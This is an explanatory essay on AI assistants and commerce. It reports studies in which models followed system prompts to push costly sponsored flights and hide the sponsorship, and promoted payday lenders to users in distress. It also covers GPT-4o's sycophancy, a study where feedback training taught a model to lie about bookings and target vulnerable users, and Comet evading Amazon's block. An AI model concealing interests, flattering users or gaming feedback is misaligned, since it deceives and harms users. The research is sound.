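Outsiders without access to OpenAI's records can still write a sponsor into an assistant's instructions and record what it recommends. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. They put the sponsor in the *system prompt*, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts, which users normally don't see.

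### A cheap flight and a sponsored one

Each model played a travel assistant on a flight-booking site. One version of the system prompt contained a request to "prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines" and listed three airlines, which the researchers drew at random. The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a similar one from a sponsor at about twice the price. The researchers deliberately worded the prompt as the company's preference rather than an order to recommend a sponsor every time.

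Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The last column of this table shows how often the model then failed to mention the sponsorship. The ranges cover richer and poorer users and, for most models, answers with and without step-by-step reasoning.

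| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship of an alternative it raised |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% |

Claude was the least likely of these five to recommend the expensive flight and the most likely to leave out the sponsorship, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Models left out the price less often, 21% of the time on average, and most of these omissions came from older or weaker models. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers.

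The models also treated customers differently. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. To find out what drove the choice, the researchers told the models how much money the user had and what commission the site would earn, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

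Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The constant α represents a general tendency to recommend sponsors, β is the weight given to the extra cost to the user, and γ is the weight given to the site's commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

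In a later run of this test, GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsor 10–15% of the time to users with $500 and 88–93% of the time to users with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed these rates. The model seems to have followed the site's request unless the user could not afford the fare, rather than weighing the company's profit against the user's loss.

A booking site can fairly promote a sponsored flight, as a human travel agent on commission might, but that does not justify hiding the sponsorship. Nor does it justify promoting payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, to a user in serious financial trouble who asks for advice. In a test of that situation, the system prompt named payday lenders and instructed the model to promote them when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted them in at most 1% of trials. Every other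 model tested did so in at least 60%, although the condition about the user's benefit gave them a reason to refuse.

### Repeating the tests

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They worked from the published description and found three faults in their own software. None of the faults produced an error message, and each distorted a result by tens of percentage points.

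Two errors involved the "judge", a second language model that reads each reply and classifies it. The researchers had limited the judge to 64 tokens of output. It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software marked every trial as unclear. The sponsored flight's share appeared to be 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. The judge was also given the reasoning that the tested model had written before its answer. That reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge treated this as proof that the user knew about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

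The remaining fault was that some models returned their answers in a data field meant for reasoning, so the software stored an empty reply and never judged the answer. This made those models look less likely to bring up a sponsored flight than they were.

With the faults fixed, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The figure still depends on which judge classifies the replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of them as recommending the sponsor, while two other judges classified 65% and 71% of the same replies that way. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in eight leading models that compared pairs of answers containing ads. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their judgements when the two answers swapped places. The exact percentages in this research are therefore less reliable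 than large differences between conditions.

The payday-loan result held up. The open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained certain words, even if it warned against payday loans. They checked 30 replies and estimated that such warnings inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, but the rate would still be very high with an error of 10%.

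### Asking for a table

In the flight test, Maier and colleagues also added a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsor.

| Added request, in summary | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
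| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The comparison table worked best, and the choice of judge made little difference to that result. But the request was for the cheapest acceptable flight as well as a table. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table did nearly as well on the open models, so much of the benefit may come from telling the model how to decide. That is easy with two similar flights, but someone who wants a comfortable mattress has no single number to sort by. A neutral table also doesn't help if the company has left the best mattress out of the data.

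Maier and colleagues argue that teaching people to make such requests would be far cheaper than retraining every assistant. They acknowledge that this would not protect the person in financial trouble, who cannot shop around. Instructions from the company are another possible safeguard, but they are unreliable. Telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, but when Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a similar instruction, it recommended the sponsor more often.

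### Persuading people to choose a book

These tests measured what models recommend, but people can ignore a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the choices of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. (Because of a logistical problem after the experiment, the researchers paid them the price of the book instead.) The software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so on average they were no better or worse than the others.

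Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed its suggestions in a row. In one version, the sponsored book came first with a neutral description. In another, the system prompt also told the model to persuade people to choose that book. A third version added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In the fourth, the model was told to persuade people without letting them notice.

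| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero, and naming books at random would give 20%. Most participants scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion condition, only 22.3% noticed any bias, though those who did usually identified the favoured books correctly.

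The models rarely made things up when promoting a sponsored book, so a ban on false claims would catch little of what they did. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, praised it more warmly and linked it to the reader's tastes. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model had played down the alternatives. This does not prove that playing them down caused the choice, because the models chose their own tactics.

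The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. The researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Labels look like weak protection against a persuasive chatbot, but the experiment does not show that they are useless.

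### Whether persuaded people were worse off

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Across conditions, 30.3% to 38.7% kept it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot genuinely convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often.

That is possible, but the test is crude. The books cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so most were not very attached to any choice. With about 400 people in each condition, a difference between two groups would have to exceed about 6.6 points to rule out chance, by the calculation used for Netflix's A/B tests. Choosing sponsors at random also made serious harm unlikely, because one suitable novel replaced another. Real advertisers pay most to promote whatever earns them most,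 which may suit the reader less.

After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points with chat placement. It fell by 1.2 points with search placement, which could easily be due to chance. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, but the larger drops with the chatbot suggest that some of its users felt misled in a way that users of the search page did not.

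### Placement and persuasion

With sponsored books listed first in both search and chat, people chose them 4.4 points more often in chat, a difference that could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by another 34.4 points. Sponsors therefore gained little from conversation alone and much more from a few sentences in the system prompt. All five models followed those sentences about equally well, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had often resisted the softer prompt in the flight test.

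The experiments show what a company could do by changing its assistant's instructions, but they are not evidence that OpenAI or Google does this. The advertising systems documented so far do not work this way. For example, *Ads for Agents* (2026) notes that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate from the answer.

These studies may be more relevant to assistants run by shops and travel sites, and to the sponsored agents that OpenAI has begun testing, because the seller has an obvious reason to write persuasive instructions in those cases. None of the studies examined such instructions in a live product.

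Two other experiments tested ads inside the answer. In one, *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues gave some of their 179 participants a chatbot that mentioned products in its replies. People who used the GPT-4o version found it more helpful than the same chatbot without ads. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, only 51.7% of participants noticed the disclosure. The groups had about 30 people each, so these results are rough.

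Ai and colleagues kept the answer the same and varied only the ad's position and whether it was labelled. People tended to like the most noticeable positions least. Labelling the ad shifted their preference towards placing it at the end of the answer, which fits ChatGPT's current layout.

### Models that do the buying

Placement had little effect on people choosing books, but it can have a large effect on a model that shops for someone. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces and gave models 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product. The marketplaces favoured certain products through methods such as sponsored positions, biased ranking, urgency messages and prices that left out part of the cost until later. The models' instructions did not mention a sponsor. With the same products and true prices, models from five families bought the best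 product 78.6% of the time without this steering and 17.3% of the time with it.

Of the eight kinds of steering, sponsored positions lowered success rates the most. On the general-shopping tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, set to reason only briefly, always bought the best product in the neutral marketplace. Its success rate fell to 63.3% with sponsored positions alone and to 51.7% with all eight kinds of steering. Allowing it more reasoning raised its success rate with all eight to 90%.

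To see why position matters so much, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the page. Before the move, the model opened that product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, it opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. In a larger marketplace with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol failed to find the best product in any of 50 steered runs, even with more reasoning. Each time, it stopped at the first page and bought something acceptable.

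The test was hard on the models because the marketplace never favoured the best product, whereas a real sponsored product may sometimes be the right one, and because buying the second-best product counted as a failure. The figures therefore show how easily a marketplace can change a model's choice, but not how much money a user would lose. A remedy similar to Maier's request also raised the model's success rate in the large marketplace from zero to 80%. The researchers made the model write down the user's requirements before browsing and check its decision before paying.

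*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents marked down products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured products endorsed by the platform. A prominent position may still help a sponsored product more than the label hurts it. A marketplace that sells its own brands could benefit by both listing them first and endorsing them. Sellers also have other ways to influence agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short promotional messages all produced large and predictable shifts in what agents chose.

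### Audits of live assistants

Independent researchers have begun to audit the products people actually use, but so far they have mostly measured where ads appear, who sees them and how answers vary. For a study published in August 2026, Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to get ads, whatever the simulated user's race. Free, ad-funded access may therefore take more attention from poorer users than from richer users on the same plan.

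*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 Google results pages that had AI-generated summaries and found no sponsored slots in the summaries. Only 164 of the pages had any search ads, because most of the searches were for information rather than something to buy. Neither audit tested whether payment had changed the wording of an answer.

For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews from the Netherlands, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A personal tone could make a biased recommendation more persuasive, though it is not evidence of bias.

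ChatGPT's recommendations also varied widely between attempts. Of all the products named in two answers to the same question, only about 18% appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products. Anyone testing whether payment affects recommendations would need to ask each question many times, or ordinary variation could look like favouritism.

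Tests of ChatGPT would also need to use its public website. Most researchers query a model through its API, but the sources cited by ChatGPT's website and its API overlapped by 12% on average. The experiments by Wu and Maier used models directly, with the researchers' own prompts, so their results may not apply to ChatGPT's public website.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, OpenAI must now submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. If that access covers system prompts and the records of how OpenAI chooses between models, auditors could look for a sponsor's influence directly instead of inferring it from thousands of answers.

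## ChatGPT in 2025: an assistant trained on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the assistant praise poor ideas and encourage angry or impulsive ones, then withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behavior *sycophancy*, meaning that an assistant agrees with users, flatters them or takes their side more than the facts justify. Nobody had instructed the model to behave this way, but OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked. ChatGPT carried no ads until more than nine months later, so an audit that looked only for sponsors would have missed the problem.

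### How approval becomes a training target

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. The company trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own answers to many prompts. *Reward signals* score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

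People can't score every answer by hand, so developers commonly collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rest. In the usual method, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and training adjusts those numbers so that this formula fits people's choices as closely as possible:

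chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person will prefer answer A, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance. Training then adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores from the reward model, which is much faster than waiting for people to judge its answers. Anything people reliably prefer will raise an answer's score, whether that is accuracy, clear writing or a compliment.

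Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also train a model, and unlike paid annotators' judgements, they cost the company nothing. OpenAI combines several kinds of signal, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, so the weight on each signal affects which answers training favours. In an invented example, a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.5 from a prediction of users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the predicted rating is added to the main signal with a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.78. Above a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher and training teaches the model to flatter.

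### The April update

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its accounts don't include a test of the same update without the ratings, so they can't establish how much of the flattery came from that signal.

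OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests covered subjects such as maths and coding, and its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that test partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to get good ratings will probably do well on such a test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

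OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the system prompt in response to the model's behavior, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and long-term satisfaction, and let users choose between personalities. YouTube had also adopted satisfaction as a measure after finding that watch time was not enough.

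### Return visits

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that by April 2025, OpenAI was paying close attention to how many people came back to ChatGPT each day or week. Among the candidate versions for an update, one called HH did best in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

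OpenAI replaced HH with a version from March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have found that version too sycophantic as well, since he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but not all of it.

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said the company looks at return visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Goodrow had defended watch time at YouTube similarly. People return to useful tools, but they may also return to one that tells them they are brilliant, and counting visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Anthropic has warned that ads create a motive to increase how often people use an assistant. A company pursuing growth without ads has that motive too.

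Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since some people would have become ill without it. Altman said serious problems affected a very small percentage of users, those in "mentally fragile states".

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated people less. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

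In a December memo, Altman then asked for "better use of user signals", which include users' one-click feedback (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). The article reports that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on this feedback. The earlier shift towards user feedback had also raised daily use considerably, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

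The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders told investors growth had recovered after the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 updates. Those updates made ChatGPT both warmer and better at workplace tasks, so the recovery doesn't show that warmth alone brought people back.

### Models trained on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested where this kind of training could lead, half a year before the GPT-4o episode. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the model on them as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples, and repeated the process with the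 new version.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a booking error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

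The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a further test of the therapy setting, most simulated users gave sensible ratings and a minority rewarded encouragement. Their background information suggested that this minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Even if every conversation with that 2% went wrong, a reviewer who read 20 conversations chosen at random from all users would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no harmful replies.

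Safeguards helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

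The researchers decided what their simulated users would reward, and they call the setting with risky choices unrealistic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many real people would reward such answers, and it is not evidence that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable users. It does show that training can teach a model to pick out a small group of users who reward such answers, if one exists. Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model generally has no information about them, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk.

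### How a thumb differs from a click

Social feeds learn mostly from implicit feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback, which in earlier cases seemed to let people correct what systems inferred from their behaviour. But people can rate an assistant's answer as soon as they finish reading it, so even a deliberate click can express the impulsive self in Kleinberg's model. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Someone who asked in earnest might have given that answer a thumbs-up long before opening the café.

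YouTube's surveys ask about videos people watched in the past week, so viewers have already seen what they are rating. The value of advice, however, often depends on what happens after someone follows it, which an immediate rating can't reflect.

An assistant can also tailor its content to a user more closely than a feed can. To please someone with a bad business plan, a feed would have to find an existing post praising a similar plan, but an assistant can write the praise using the details the person has just supplied. Because OpenAI trains a shared model, users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also influence the answers given to users who never rate any.

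### Sycophancy in newer models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

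*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested newer models on posts from the same forum, both through the websites ordinary users see and through the APIs developers use. It counted four kinds of sycophancy: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account without question, and telling both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault. The table combines all four.

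| Model | Consumer website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Some of this is ordinary tact, since a kind person also softens criticism. Telling both sides that they are blameless is harder to excuse, and ChatGPT did so 24.2 percentage points more often on its website than through its API. DeepSeek did so less often on its website (43%) than through its API (82.3%). Consumer websites may add hidden instructions that make a model warmer, but Klem and Peters could not determine what caused the differences. Tests that use only APIs may underestimate how much chatbots flatter the public.

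OpenAI seems to have reduced open praise, though an assistant that flatters less can still accept a user's one-sided story. Klem and Peters cite an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78 for overt flattery in ChatGPT, on a scale that goes up to 3.

### Whether people prefer it

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more likely to say they would return. Because few people enjoy disapproval, we can't tell from this comparison whether they would prefer flattery to a neutral answer.

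In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an assistant and choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week study, people assigned to a sycophantic assistant became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

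More flattery does not always increase user approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions whose system prompts called for accuracy, mild sycophancy or strong sycophancy. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But when 200 people each discussed policy with one of the four versions, they rated the accurate version lower than the default, with average satisfaction of 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41.

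The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default on satisfaction, respect or trust. Training may already have made the default about as agreeable as people like, though a score of 4.41 out of 5 also leaves little room for improvement. The accurate version may have lost points for its tone as well as for disagreeing, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

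In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who read conversations with chatbots tended to view excitement favourably and obsequiousness unfavourably. Users may have objected to GPT-4o's April update because its flattery was clumsy. A company that relied on complaints would catch clumsy flattery more easily than warm, plausible agreement.

Even so, some people remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) reported that they were protesting partly because its successor seemed cold.

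### What pushes the other way

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to avoid flattery. Subscribers can cancel if its advice is bad, and business customers pay for work they can check. A programmer, for example, soon finds out if code doesn't run, even if the assistant praised the plan. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, and that losing subscribers remained a problem. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, and Anthropic reached that figure without having the most popular chatbot.

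Published rules also help. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so outsiders can hold the company to that standard. But the rule was already in place in April 2025, when OpenAI gave good user metrics more weight than the testers' doubts.

These pressures work best where customers can tell a good answer from a pleasant one. In personal matters they often can't, and a subscriber who enjoys flattery has a reason to keep paying. OpenAI could ask people some weeks later how its advice had turned out, which would be better than relying on an immediate thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But someone who lost a friend after ChatGPT assured them they were right might still rate the advice highly and blame the friend.

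## Amazon v. Perplexity: agents that shop for the user

An assistant can act as well as advise, but it usually has to act on somebody else's website. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued to stop it in November 2025. Power Ventures and the independent Twitter apps lost their access after the platforms objected, and this case tests whether people can now use their own agents to shop on a platform.

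### How Comet shops

Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month, and made it free to everyone that October. Suppose someone asks Comet's assistant to buy a steel kettle for under $40. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where a model works out the next step and sends back an instruction. The browser follows it, and the cycle repeats until the kettle is bought. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

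The assistant uses the same links and buttons as a person, so a shop doesn't need to build anything for it or agree to its visits. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that the assistant can skip sponsored products and rank the others by what the user wants. In this respect it resembles the agents Maes proposed, but it isn't user-owned, because Perplexity chooses and runs the model, and the user can't inspect it.

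### What Amazon alleged

The dispute began in November 2024, a year before the lawsuit, when Amazon objected to Perplexity buying goods for its subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon detected Comet in its store and blocked it on the 19th. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

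*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), by Amazon's lawyer, set out the company's objections four days before it sued. Comet identified itself to websites as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily tell when software was shopping. Comet's assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, and it did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Security researchers had also shown that attackers could trick Comet into giving away private data. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the anti-hacking law Facebook had used against Power Ventures, and under a similar California law.

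A new browser can have an innocent reason to call itself Chrome, since many websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Educated Guesswork notes that Chrome's own label includes names associated with Firefox and Safari for the same reason. This is a reasonable explanation for the original label, but a poor one for an update that defeated Amazon's block.

Perplexity argued that the assistant acts in the user's place and has the user's permissions. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," it said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Amazon replied that delivery apps and online travel agencies also act for customers, but identify themselves to restaurants and airlines.

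### The rulings

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant in its Comet browser out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, but delayed the order for seven days, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports. The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

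On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. The anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In their view, Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals for using such agents.

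On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon's claims continue in the lower court because the appeal decided only whether Amazon's chance of winning was high enough to justify an order before trial.

Perplexity won because of where its software runs, without the court accepting that an agent inherits its user's permissions. A case about an agent that logged in to Amazon from a company's own data centre would look more like Power Ventures. According to HaystackID, the judges acknowledged that more autonomous designs could lead to a different result.

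Amazon also has remedies that don't depend on the anti-hacking law. The judges added in a footnote that it could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks what this means for users, since the court has now said that they are the ones accessing the site. Amazon suspended some customers' accounts before reversing course, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Customers who could lose their accounts may decide not to use an agent, even if the anti-hacking law allows it.

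### What Amazon stands to lose

In the quarter before the lawsuit, Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising, 22% more than a year earlier. Much of this revenue depends on people looking at sponsored listings as they shop. Perplexity argued that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales. It could, but the increase might have to be large to make up for the lost advertising. Suppose a seller pays Amazon a 15% commission on a $30 product, and a person typically clicks two sponsored listings, at $1 each, before buying. Amazon earns $6.50 from that purchase. If an agent buys the product without clicking an ad, Amazon earns $4.50. On these invented figures, if all shoppers switched to agents, purchases would have to rise by 44% for Amazon to earn as much as before.

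An agent that does load or click ads causes a different problem, because Amazon's advertisers pay to reach people. Amazon said in its complaint that it had to find and remove the agents' ad views before billing advertisers.

Amazon might lose less than this suggests, because sponsored positions strongly influenced the agents that Li, Epperson and colleagues tested in imitation marketplaces. If agents on real shopping sites behave the same way, sellers will still have a reason to pay for those positions. Amazon would keep some of its advertising income, and customers would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

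Amazon could also lose its direct relationship with customers, who would tell Perplexity what they wanted and might let it compare other shops. In April 2025, Amazon demonstrated its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites. According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents eventually, but on Amazon's terms.

### Agents on agreed terms

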